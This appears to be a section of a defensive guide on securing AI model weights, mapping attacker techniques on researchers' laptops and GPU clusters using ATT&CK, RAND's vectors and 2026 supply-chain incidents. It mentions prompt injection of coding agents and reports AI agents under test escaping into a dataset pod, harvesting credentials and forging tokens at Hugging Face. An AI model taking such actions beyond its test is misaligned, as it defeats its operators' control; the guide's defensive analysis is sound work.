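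A developer can still work out how large the error would have to be to change a decision. In the earlier ranking that favored prevalence, Data from Cloud Storage had a prevalence score of 4 and ranked behind Credentials in Files. It would rank ahead if its true prevalence score were above about 6.3 and the other scores stayed the same. An undercount of that size is plausible for a technique that looks like a researcher loading a checkpoint, so the developer should treat the two techniques as tied.

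### How far sources and analysts disagree

Real data are consistent with large gaps in coverage. A third of techniques were missing from every source that Cyentia (2023) compared. Cyentia also warns that the sources differ greatly in what they can observe, what they measure and how they report it. Adding their counts together would therefore mix different quantities. *Making the Most of Fragmented Supervision*, a study of software that labels report sentences by technique, describes a similar problem in labeled collections of threat reports, which differ in coverage and level of detail. A few techniques account for most of the labels, perhaps because attackers favor them or because reports describe them more often.

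Analysts can also read the same report differently. In Pennington's training example, two analysts both record a command-line interface, a scheduled task and an uncommon port. Only one of them notes an exploit used to gain privileges. This is a teaching illustration, but three studies from 2026 measured agreement between people who label reports. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

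κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two annotators labeled sentences from threat reports with 211 ATT&CK techniques, leaving out sub-techniques. They then reviewed 981 sentences with low agreement again. After this review, mean agreement (kappa) was 0.68 across 114 techniques, and 49 of these (43%) still did not exceed the study's quality threshold of 0.7. A developer that works with sub-techniques, which make up most of the example path, should probably expect more disagreement.

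*A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) set an easier task. Two researchers rated on a three-point scale whether 147 existing technique labels from 25 reports were correct, and their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.67. Because the labels had already been assigned, this does not measure how often the two would have chosen the same technique on their own.

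The most encouraging result comes from *CTI2TTP* (2026), in which annotators trained on a written guideline reached 0.76 on a new set of reports. Their most common disagreements included sentences that implied a technique without naming it, such as by describing an effect but not its mechanism. A developer that codes its own reports should write down how to treat such cases.

These studies measure agreement rather than accuracy, and they did not test MITRE's own analysts. *Help us understand how ATT&CK techniques are interpreted in practice*, an ongoing study at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), examines how often technique assignments differ and how context affects them. For now, coding looks like a smaller source of error than detection or publication, because two trained people mostly agree on what a report describes, while unpublished intrusions cannot be coded at all.

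### RAND's attack vectors compared with ATT&CK

A list compiled under different rules can include attacks that public reports miss. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies 38 attack vectors (ways of advancing toward the theft of weights) in nine categories, drawing on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if a majority of the experts who commented judged the vector new but likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it without leaving public evidence. MITRE's current rules exclude techniques that are merely likely. Testimony without public evidence resembles the "underreported" grade of 2020, which MITRE could admit at its discretion. MITRE now gives priority to contributions with clear public references.

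RAND considered using ATT&CK as a structure but decided against it, to focus on weight theft and avoid extra terminology. The following comparison is the author's own, not RAND's or MITRE's. It matches vectors to techniques by name and general scope, so a developer should check each row against the current entries before using it.

| RAND's category (number of vectors) | Fit with ATT&CK | Reason |
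|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Mostly close | ATT&CK describes exploiting software flaws, but a large stock of unknown flaws is a resource rather than a step |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Close | Phishing, Credentials in Files and Cloud Accounts cover much of it |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Partial | An attacker may plant a backdoor in a protocol or algorithm years before the intrusion |
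| Bypassing the primary security system (3) | Partial | A wrong setting or a forgotten copy is the defender's weakness; ATT&CK describes what the attacker does with it |
| AI-specific vectors (5) | Mixed | Tampered machine-learning packages resemble T1195.001; copying a model through its answers has no close match among older techniques |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Partial or none | Wiretaps resemble network eavesdropping, but reading a machine's stray emissions does not |
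| Unauthorized physical access (7) | Mostly none | An armed break-in or a military takeover is not behavior inside a network |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Close or partial | Tampered code fits well; a supplier who merely holds information fits less well |
| Human intelligence (5) | Mostly none | ATT&CK describes the use of an account, but not the bribe that obtained it |

Some of the gaps exist because Strom and colleagues limit ATT&CK to how attackers operate in computer networks, so it omits armed break-ins by design. A ranking built only from ATT&CK would give these routes no score, even though a thief could use them. The fifth row may also be changing, since MITRE added AI-focused techniques in version 20. Training a rival model on another model's answers, as Anthropic alleged of operators linked to Alibaba, requires no intrusion.

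RAND also asked its experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector is for each attacker class. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. Experts largely agreed on the first four categories, where ATT&CK fits best overall. Their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual access to networks. On the AI-specific vectors, most agreed only that the uncertainty is substantial. Expert guidance for developers therefore tends to be weakest where ATT&CK is also least useful.

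The public record is also thinnest for the strongest attackers. RAND writes that most advanced persistent threats (well-resourced groups that stay inside a network) go undiscovered for years. Many of its national security experts said the public never learned of the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew about. Outsiders can't check this testimony, but it supports more caution for OC4 than for OC3 about treating a technique as rare because it has few recorded uses.

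The mismatch grows when the target is knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the methods and design know-how that improve AI systems, and identified 44 attack vectors. Such insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Participants in the study rated human-intelligence threats, and other risks outside computer networks, as highly feasible for all five attacker classes. A researcher can give away an insight at a conference without any intrusion, so the loss would not appear in a log or match an ATT&CK technique. The example developer's ranking is for its checkpoint, and the developer would need a separate one for its training methods.

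### Filling the gaps

Private incident data can recover some of what victims never publish. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense built its Sightings Ecosystem for this purpose, as an anonymous repository of technique detections from many contributors. The repository still misses techniques that contributors do not detect. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* acknowledges that sensors may be unable to observe a technique directly, in which case malware on the machine may be the only hint. An attacker who signs in with a stolen password and installs nothing may not leave that hint.

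A red team can test which attacks work on the developer's own systems, including those that sensors miss. If it reaches the checkpoint through a forgotten backup account, that route exists even if no attacker has used one like it. However, the finding doesn't show how often attackers try this, and red teams also tend to find only what they know how to look for.

Expert judgment is almost the only guide to some of RAND's vectors. RAND circulated draft scores, asked for corrections, held workshops and discarded claims that existing evidence contradicted. But most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the final scores are rough averages of their opinions, which differed most for OC4 and OC5. A developer that uses such scores should keep the range of answers as well as the average.

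For attacks on the model itself, a developer can add entries from ATLAS and grade them by maturity: shown in a laboratory, demonstrated against a working product, or used by a real attacker. Without grades, a research result would count as much as a recorded theft. Even with grades, a successful demonstration does not show that a thief would choose that method when stealing a password is easier.

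The last source is the system's design, which the developer already used to look for techniques missing from the groups' records. Listing everyone and everything that can read the checkpoint, including backup systems, repair staff and the cloud provider, can reveal routes that nobody has reported. But the list can always be extended, and each added route takes attention away from techniques that attackers are known to use.

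MITRE gives a similar reason for relying on incidents. Strom and colleagues argue that basing the model on real events keeps it focused on threats that defenders are likely to meet, rather than theoretical techniques that attackers would find too difficult or not useful enough. The argument is convincing for a shared public catalog. ATT&CK already has more techniques than any company can cover, and there would be no record of use for ranking techniques added without evidence from incidents. Pennington likewise advises analysts to prioritize what is known over what is unknown.

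It is less convincing as a limit on what one developer considers. Strom and colleagues accept that where little threat intelligence exists, a model built with ATT&CK's methods may need significant theoretical or red-team material. They suggest building automation as an example and call such a model valid and potentially useful, though not part of ATT&CK. The theft of model weights is a similar case, at least for routes outside ordinary networks.

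The example developer could therefore keep two lists. The first ranks observed techniques by score. The second contains the additions, each with its source and one of the four evidence grades, but no prevalence score. The developer might reserve a fifth of its security budget (an invented figure) for the second list. When allocating that money, it would compare the bribed technician with other poorly documented routes rather than with Cloud Accounts, which has 21 recorded examples.

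## Mapping attacks on researchers' workstations and tools

Mapping identifies where in the developer's systems an attacker would use each ranked technique. Steps 1 and 2 of the example path happen on a researcher's laptop, which runs more unfamiliar code than most office computers and often holds more powerful credentials.

Researchers install new packages all the time, and each can bring in dozens of others that nobody at the company chose. They work in notebooks, which are documents that mix text with code that can be run piece by piece. They load model files from public websites, and some file formats can run code when opened. Code editor extensions can usually read whatever the researcher can. Many researchers also use coding agents, tools in which a language model reads files and runs commands for the user. Tokens for the cloud, the code host and the experiment tracker (a service that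 records training runs) often sit in files for months because researchers don't want to sign in several times a day.

A research team that wants to try a new method on the day it comes out can't be restricted to a short list of approved programs, as bank tellers can. The developer should therefore assume that hostile code will sometimes run on a laptop, and limit what that code can steal.

### A tampered package and the credentials it finds

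In step 1 (T1195.001), the attacker alters software the researcher has reason to trust. Most malware on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, arrives as a new package, often with a name that resembles a popular one. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) distinguishes this from malware that attackers insert into widely used packages. Checking the name doesn't help against the second kind, because the name and the project's history are genuine. Python's installer, pip, fetches the newest version of a package unless the user specifies another.

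The attacker can then run code with the researcher's permissions. The traces may include a new file in Python's library folder and a connection to an unfamiliar server, though attackers can choose a server name that looks legitimate. In one 2026 case, the malware sent stolen data to a domain containing the package's name.

In step 2, the malware searches the laptop for credentials in files (T1552.001) and for private keys (T1552.004). In April 2026, the security vendor Security Arsenal published a detection rule for this, which flags Python and similar programs that read credential files outside their expected context. The rule is for Windows logs, so a developer whose staff use Macs would have to rewrite it. It would also need a lot of tuning, since researchers' own scripts routinely read the same files.

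The same malware usually performs both steps, perhaps within seconds. An alert on step 2 may come too late to prevent the theft, but it shows the security team which credentials to revoke.

### Compromises of packages used in AI work

An early case affected Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package. In December 2024, attackers published two versions that installed a cryptocurrency miner, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*. In three cases from 2026, the attackers wanted credentials rather than the victims' computing power.

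**LiteLLM, March 2026.** LiteLLM gives programs one interface to many AI companies' models, so it often runs where the keys for those services are stored. The group TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. Tampering with Trivy exposed a token for publishing on PyPI, and on March 24 the group used that token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The malware looked for SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for cloud services and Kubernetes (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026).

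LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI counted 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer period fits the download count better. At LiteLLM's usual rate of 15 to 20 million installs a week, 40 minutes would produce at most about 80,000 downloads, even if every user fetched the newest version. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, reported that an analysis from August dates the start of the exposure even earlier.

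Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, because automated jobs install the same package repeatedly. An archive of stolen data gives a better indication. The security company Hudson Rock examined the archive and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases "may have exposed" these credentials. A company's presence in the archive does not show that anyone later broke into it.

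The attack was discovered largely because of a bug in the malware, and could otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* describes how Callum McMahon, an engineer at the company, began by investigating a frozen laptop. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that one of the malicious versions ran every time Python started and then started Python again, so copies multiplied until the machine ran out of memory.

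**LiteLLM, October 2026.** LiteLLM improved its release process after a compromise in March, but was compromised again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second compromise to a master key that LiteLLM had committed to a public repository in May. The team noticed and removed the file containing it but never revoked the key. An unidentified attacker used the key to obtain access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, and then published a malicious version through LiteLLM's release process.

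That version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. It searched for browser cookies and the login files of coding agents as well as the usual cloud credentials. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that several security companies spotted it within six minutes, long before PyPI removed it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

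TanStack is a set of JavaScript packages for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 of these packages in an attack that reached OpenAI, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* reported that the attackers took over TanStack's legitimate release process in the middle of a build and did not need a stolen publishing password. The same campaign compromised a Python package from the AI developer Mistral.

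OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says malware infected two employees' devices and took "limited credential material" from source code repositories those employees could access. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications, so the company replaced them and required Mac users to update. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers reached its intellectual property or misused the stolen credentials. The notice does not explain how OpenAI detected the infection or how long it lasted.

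OpenAI was already rolling out a setting that refuses very new packages, but the two devices did not have it yet. The company says the setting would have prevented the download. A developer could have the same gap if it records this control as "in place" when the rollout has only begun.

### Other ways into a researcher's accounts

The table lists several alternatives for an attacker who can't tamper with a package, each with the technique that seems closest. The developer should check the technique identifiers against version 20 of ATT&CK and the current release of ATLAS before copying them into a plan.

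| Attack | Identifier | What the attacker gains | Trace | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing with a fake sign-in page | T1566.002 Spearphishing Link | Password, one-time code and often the session | Sign-in from a new device soon after a click on a link | Passkeys; sign-in only from company devices |
| Deceiving the help desk by phone | T1566.004 Spearphishing Voice (nearest match) | A password reset or a newly registered sign-in device | A reset, then a sign-in from an unknown device | Identity check by video or through a manager; a delay before new devices work |
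| Stealing a session cookie | T1539 Steal Web Session Cookie | An account that is already signed in | One session in use from two devices | Short sessions bound to the device |
| Malicious model file | AML.T0011.000 Unsafe AI Artifacts (ATLAS) | Code running as the researcher | A model loader that starts a shell or opens a connection | Safe formats; loading in isolation |
| Exposed notebook server | T1133 External Remote Services | Code running on the notebook's machine | Unknown addresses in the server's log | Local access only; sign-in through the identity provider |
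| Malicious editor extension | T1176.002 IDE Extensions | Access to the researcher's files and code | An extension that reads credential files after an update | A list of approved extensions; delayed updates |
| Hostile text that a coding agent reads | AML.T0051.001 Indirect Prompt Injection (ATLAS) | Actions with the agent's permissions | Commands unrelated to the task in the agent's log | Narrow permissions; isolation; approval of risky commands |

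Passkeys would defeat fake sign-in windows like TA419's, but they do much less against cookie theft. A browser receives its session cookie after the user has signed in, so malware that copies the cookie from the laptop needs neither the password nor the passkey.

The help desk can undo the benefit too. A researcher who loses a phone needs a way back into their account, and an attacker who sounds like that researcher can ask for the same help. A stricter identity check might lock a real employee out for half a day, but that seems reasonable for accounts that can read a checkpoint.

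Model files saved in pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, can include instructions that Python carries out while loading the file. A researcher who downloads a pickled model and loads it to compare its weights with another model's may therefore run a stranger's program. The model may still work normally afterward, so the researcher may not notice.

A notebook server is meant to run whatever code its user sends. If a researcher makes it reachable from the internet without a password, perhaps to work from home, an attacker can run code on it without an exploit. The server may run on a machine in the cluster, in which case the attacker doesn't need to compromise the researcher's laptop first.

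Editor extensions have the same supply-chain problem as packages. The day before the March attack on LiteLLM, TeamPCP compromised VS Code extensions from the security company Checkmarx, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). A developer that checks packages but lets extensions update automatically would have missed this attack.

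### Coding agents as a route to credentials

Coding agents need access to be useful, but developers tend to give them more than they need. LiteLLM ran an experimental platform on which agents proposed changes to its code. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the platform held a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of the whole organization. The attacker used the leaked master key to get into the platform, and the token gave them control of every LiteLLM repository. Giving the agents an identity whose only permission was to propose changes to one repository would have contained much of the damage.

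Agents can also leave credentials in logs. While still investigating the October attack, LiteLLM said it had seen cases in which Claude Code put a user's GitHub token into the text of a response, where any system that records responses would store it. LiteLLM later warned that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete. Its final account points to the agent platform as the source of the attacker's tokens, not to recorded responses as it had first suspected. In a separate incident in March, a bug in LiteLLM's own logging exposed request headers with API keys to anyone who could read the logs. Developers should therefore remove tokens from records of agent traffic before saving them, and protect those records like a store of credentials.

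Hostile text is harder to control. Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, warned after the March attack that any file an agent reads could be used to manipulate it, as The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reported. Neither LiteLLM compromise depended on such manipulation. But an agent that can read a credential file, install packages and reach the internet can carry out steps 1 and 2 by itself, so it makes sense to remove at least one of those abilities.

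### Choosing among four controls

**Short-lived credentials bound to hardware** limit how an attacker can use the credentials the malware finds. The cloud provider issues a token that lasts, for example, an hour, and accepts it only with proof from a key in the laptop's security chip. Software cannot copy that key, so a stolen token is useless on another machine.

Automatic expiry also limits the damage when people forget to revoke credentials or don't replace them all at once. LiteLLM's master key leaked in May and still worked in October. Aqua, the company behind Trivy, replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in, but not all at the same time. It believes the attacker could have used a token that was still valid to steal the new ones.

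Short-lived tokens require researchers to sign in more often and create some work for the engineers who maintain the system. A training job that runs for weeks can't depend on a researcher's one-hour token, so it needs its own identity in the cluster. Some experiment trackers may accept only long-lived keys, in which case the developer can at least restrict what each key can do.

Developers also make exceptions to security rules for convenience. After March, LiteLLM allowed releases only from an account bound to one office laptop. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reported that the project had relaxed this rule in the week of the October attack so that two engineers could ship fixes every day. The original rule might have blocked the attacker's release, but an attacker with an owner's token could perhaps have changed the rule first.

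This control does not stop attacks carried out through the infected laptop. Malware there can send requests while the researcher is signed in, and the security chip will authenticate them. The control also does not protect session cookies for services without device binding.

**A package mirror with a waiting period** addresses T1195.001 directly. The mirror is the company's own copy of the public index, and it withholds each new version for a few days. Suppose 200 researchers at the example developer each reinstall an affected package once in a 40-hour week, at random times (invented figures). A malicious version available for two and a half working hours would reach 200 × 2.5 / 40 = 12.5 laptops on average. With a three-day wait, it would reach none if somebody found it within those three days.

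PyPI recommends such waiting periods and gives three days as an example. It removed both malicious LiteLLM releases within three hours, and Telnyx, another package from the March campaign, in less than four. But these are only the attacks that somebody noticed, and malware that goes unnoticed for a week would get past a three-day wait.

Waiting also relies on other people to find the malware. McMahon found the March malware because he had installed it, and if everyone waited, nobody would find malware that way. The October case is more reassuring, since security companies that scan new releases found the malware within minutes.

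A waiting period can hold up research by delaying useful updates. After the March attack, FutureSearch began staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. It later deployed an old version with a billing fault and found that the fix had been available for three weeks. Delay is more dangerous when the new version fixes a security flaw. LiteLLM points out that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to work out how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. PyPI therefore advises combining the waiting period with vulnerability scanning, so that security fixes can skip the wait. The developer would also need a quick way to approve packages that researchers need urgently.

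The wait can be set on each laptop, but a researcher can bypass it with one command-line option. A mirror enforces the wait for everyone if the network blocks direct access to PyPI. The developer should also use lock files, which record a cryptographic fingerprint of every package so that the installer can reject anything that differs. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs during the March attack took the latest version.

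Neither measure covers all software with a familiar name. In March, users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image used fixed versions. In October, the attacker replaced the images behind labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", so users who relied on a label received the malware. Checking signatures wouldn't have exposed the malware either, because LiteLLM's own process had signed the malicious release. Images need fixed fingerprints too, and editor extensions need their own waiting period.

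**Isolated development environments** separate unfamiliar code from the researcher's credentials. Each project runs in a container or virtual machine that holds its code and data but not the home folder, the browser or the main cloud token, and that can connect only to approved servers. A tampered package would have access to little worth stealing and would have trouble sending it out.

Researchers would notice this control more than the others, because they would have to set up environments, move files between them and request access to new sites, and debugging on a GPU would be slower. The example developer might estimate a loss of two hours per researcher per week at first (an invented figure), which is too much to impose on everyone without a trial. Isolation also doesn't protect the credentials the project needs, and an attacker may break out of a container (T1611). The March malware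 tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. Moving a researcher's work into the cluster could therefore make matters worse if the environment holds a powerful cluster token.

**Safe model formats** take the least effort to adopt. Safetensors, a common one, stores arrays of numbers and a description of them, with no executable code. Converting old files takes some work, and a few kinds of training state don't fit. Some models come with their own Python code, which a researcher may have to run to use the model, and the format doesn't protect against that code. It also doesn't detect whether someone has altered the weights to make the model misbehave.

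The example developer should begin with credentials, because tampered packages, model files and extensions, as well as exposed notebooks, all let an attacker search files for tokens. Short-lived, bound tokens are less useful to an attacker who finds them. The mirror can follow quickly because it requires little from researchers day to day. Safe formats can become the default for outside models, and models with no safe version can be opened on an isolated machine. It makes most sense to start full isolation with coding agents and the few researchers whose accounts can read a finished checkpoint. If it works well, the developer can extend it to other teams.

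## Mapping attacks on training clusters

The attacker has taken a researcher's cloud credential from the laptop but still has to reach the checkpoint. In steps 3 to 6 of the example path, the attacker signs in to the GPU cluster, finds out what runs there, breaks out of a container, and collects the host machine's credentials. Only the container escape is likely to need a software flaw. In the other steps, the attacker uses a valid identity to do things the cluster permits.

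### Three kinds of identity

A Kubernetes cluster consists of machines called nodes. Each node runs pods, which are groups of one or more containers that start and stop together. To start a training run, a researcher sends a request to the API server, which handles every change to the cluster. A scheduler then picks nodes with free GPUs. Namespaces divide the cluster into named areas, often one per project.

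A normal training run involves three kinds of identity:

- the researcher's cloud account, which the identity provider checks;
- a service account, which is an identity for programs (by default, Kubernetes puts a token for one inside each container);
- the machine role, a cloud identity that belongs to the node itself.

A researcher signs in from a laptop and submits a job. The job runs under a service account and uses that account or the machine role to read training data and write checkpoints. Researchers need this route every day, so a firewall can't block it. The laptop, scheduler and storage may be on separate networks, but permissions connect them, so an attacker can follow the same route by taking over one identity after another.

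### Signing in and looking around

In step 3 (T1078.004), the attacker signs in as the researcher. The cloud provider accepts the credential because it is genuine, and the account's permissions determine what the attacker can do next. The identity provider's sign-in log and the cloud's audit log both record the sign-in. A sign-in from an unfamiliar device would stand out, but requests sent through the infected laptop look like the researcher's own.

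The developer can accept sign-ins only from company devices and give researchers a default role that lets them submit jobs but not read finished checkpoints. Anyone who needs to read a checkpoint requests a second role, which a colleague must approve and which expires after a few hours.

In step 4 (T1613), the attacker asks the API server for a list of pods, namespaces and service accounts. The response may reveal which jobs are training the most valuable model and which accounts they use. Developers often let every researcher list everything because it helps with debugging. The API server's audit log can record each request, though some managed Kubernetes services keep this log only if the customer turns it on.

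The developer can alert on an account that suddenly looks through many unfamiliar namespaces or is repeatedly denied access. Alerting on every listing would be useless because researchers list pods all day. Limiting researchers to their own projects' namespaces blocks most of this step. The developer should set even stricter limits on who can read secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys.

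The example path omits an action between steps 4 and 5. The attacker needs code running in a container before they can escape from it, so they submit a job from the researcher's account. ATT&CK lists this action as a separate technique, Deploy Container (T1610).

### Escaping to the host

All containers on a node share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which restricts what each container can see and do. In step 5 (T1611), the attacker gets around those restrictions by using a permission or exploiting a flaw. A pod can be configured to run in "privileged" mode or to open the node's own folders, and some monitoring and storage software needs this access. The API server applies an admission policy before it accepts a pod, and this policy can reject such requests from researchers. The audit log then records the rejection.

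GPU clusters have an additional weak point in the software that containers need to connect to the GPU driver on a node. For NVIDIA GPUs, this is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, part of which runs with high privileges on the node whenever a GPU container starts. *NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in that part, CVE-2025-23266, that lets a malicious container take full control of the node. According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA warned that an attack could also lead to data tampering and information disclosure. In 2024, Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that also allowed full control of the node.

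Wiz reported the 2025 flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15, and Wiz published the details on July 17. MITRE's public record of the flaw includes a July 18 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists no exploitation. The assessment is weak evidence about what attackers did later, because it was made only a day after the details came out.

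The exploit arrives inside the container image, so keeping a node off the internet doesn't protect it from this flaw. Wiz advises first patching the nodes that are likely to run images from untrusted or public sources. In the example, the attacker can submit any image that the researcher could, so every GPU node that accepts researchers' jobs needs urgent patching. The developer could allow only images from its own build system, but this would slow down researchers who change their images several times a day.

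A sensor on the node can detect a container escape when a process from the container starts running outside it. The attacker may then turn the sensor off, so the sensor should send its records to another machine immediately.

### Collecting the machine's credentials

Cloud providers run a metadata service that each machine can reach at an internal address. A program on the machine can request temporary credentials for the machine's role from this service, so engineers don't have to store a password on every node. In step 6 (T1552.005), the attacker makes the same request. If the role can read every storage bucket, an attacker who controls one node can reach the checkpoint.

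A request to the metadata service for a node's credentials usually leaves no entry in the cloud's audit log, but later use of the credentials does. Suspicious signs include a machine role that starts listing buckets and a node's credentials being used outside the cluster. The developer can block pods from reaching the metadata service, but an attacker who has escaped to the node gets around the block. Removing storage permissions from the machine role and giving each job its own identity is therefore more important. An attacker who controls the node can still steal the tokens of jobs running there, but not those of jobs on other nodes.

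Some attacks reach the metadata service without a container escape. MLflow, which records training runs and tracks models, has a flaw (CVE-2026-64849) that lets someone without a login make its server send requests to internal addresses. SecurityWeek reported that attackers were using the flaw to reach metadata services and steal cloud credentials. If pods can reach the metadata service, patching the container toolkit does not stop this kind of attack.

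### How shared accounts spread a compromise

Suppose the example developer has 40 projects, each with its own storage bucket, and runs every training job under one service account that can read all the buckets. An attacker who takes over any job can then read all 40. If each project had a separate account with access only to its own bucket, the attacker could read just one.

Sharing the account also makes the response harder. All reads appear in the log under the same account, so investigators can't easily tell which job was responsible. Disabling the account would stop training on all 40 projects, so the security team might hesitate for hours while the attacker keeps reading.

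The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face followed a similar route. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. The agents were OpenAI models taking a test, but their methods are still relevant. According to the security company Elastic, they used a malicious dataset to take control of a pod that processed datasets, then collected credentials and moved to other clusters.

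noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes this movement as based on identity rather than exploits. The agents used credentials from the metadata service to request new service account tokens. They also found a signing key among the cluster's secrets, which let them create valid tokens of their own. The closest ATT&CK entries are probably Steal Application Access Token (T1528) and Forge Web Credentials (T1606).

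Separate accounts offer little protection once an attacker can forge tokens for any of them. Revoking individual tokens doesn't help, so the developer has to replace the signing key, which may interrupt every service that relies on it. Keeping the key in a separate signing service, rather than in the cluster's secrets, would make it harder to steal.

Elastic matched its own detection rules to each stage of the intrusion and says the rules already cover these kinds of behavior. But it did this matching after the details were public, so the match is weaker evidence than an alert during the attack would be.

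### Attacks on Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that distributes Python programs across many machines. Its job interface runs the code a user submits, on many servers without requiring a login. Security researchers list this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022. According to GitLab's advisory database, Ray's maintainers dispute the report because they don't intend Ray for use outside a strictly controlled network.

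In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo Security described two campaigns against exposed Ray servers. Oligo disclosed the first campaign in March 2024, after attackers had been exploiting a flaw in Ray since late 2023. It discovered the second, by different attackers, in November 2025, and thinks the campaign could have begun in September 2024. The second group mainly mined cryptocurrency, but also searched for cloud credentials and opened remote connections to the machines.

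The attackers spread by using Ray's scheduler to run their program on every node. When a job failed, they read the error messages in Ray's job history and corrected the program. They limited processor use to about 60% to avoid attention. In one case, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity while a hidden miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory.

The number of Ray servers exposed to the internet grew from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign to more than 230,000. Some are decoys set up by researchers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the figure is not a count of victims. It also excludes private clusters, but their job interfaces should still require a login because the attacker in the example is already inside the network with a researcher's identity.

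A private network may not be enough to protect Ray, because attackers can exploit a second flaw, CVE-2025-62593, through a developer's Firefox or Safari browser without direct access to Ray. The flaw's entry in OSV, a public vulnerability database, dates from November 2025 (*CVE-2025-62593*, 2025). The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on August 17, 2026, almost nine months later.

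| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | Exposure | Use in real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23266, NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 9.0 | Versions up to 1.17.7, especially on nodes that run untrusted images | None known to CISA on July 18, 2025 |
| CVE-2023-48022, Ray | Maintainers dispute that it is a flaw | More than 230,000 servers on the internet, including decoys | Yes, since late 2023 |
| CVE-2025-62593, Ray | 9.4 | Versions before 2.52.0 | Yes, listed by CISA in August 2026 |
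| CVE-2026-64849, MLflow | 9.3 | Default tracking servers that attackers can reach | Yes, in 2026 |

A flaw's severity poorly predicts whether attackers will use it. The flaw with the longest record of attacks is the one that the software's maintainers don't accept as a flaw. A developer that only looked for missing patches could overlook it because, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz, there was no fixed version to upgrade to.

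Most of this evidence concerns criminals who wanted computing power or credentials. It is a reason to plan for OC3 attackers using these techniques, but it doesn't show how a state institution would look for model weights.

### Firmware, accelerators and gaps in ATT&CK

ATT&CK describes most of steps 3 to 6 well and lists the first Ray campaign as C0045. For the hardware beneath the containers, the threat analysis by Guo and Tomlinson is more useful than ATT&CK.

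Their draft for NIST pays particular attention to baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A BMC is a small processor on a server's motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely, even when its operating system isn't working. It can change startup settings and install firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. An attacker who takes over a BMC can therefore control the server without appearing in the operating system's logs.

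Malicious code in the UEFI firmware, which starts the operating system, can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the hard drive. Guo and Tomlinson consider such attacks feasible after a successful BMC attack, or when a customer rents a whole physical server. A hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks software before it runs, can help detect changes to the firmware. The example developer rents its cluster, so the cloud provider controls the BMCs and most of the firmware. The developer should ask how the provider checks a server between customers.

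The table below matches threats from the draft to ATT&CK as informally as the earlier comparison with RAND's vectors did. Like that comparison, it needs to be checked against the current ATT&CK entries.

| Part of the cluster | Threat | Closest ATT&CK entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers and virtual machines | Escape to the host | T1611 Escape to Host | Good |
| Startup firmware | Code that survives reinstallation | T1542.001 System Firmware | Good |
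| BMC | Control of a server beneath its operating system | T1542 Pre-OS Boot | Partial: covers changes to startup but not remote control |
| Accelerator memory | One job reads data that an earlier job left behind | None | Poor |
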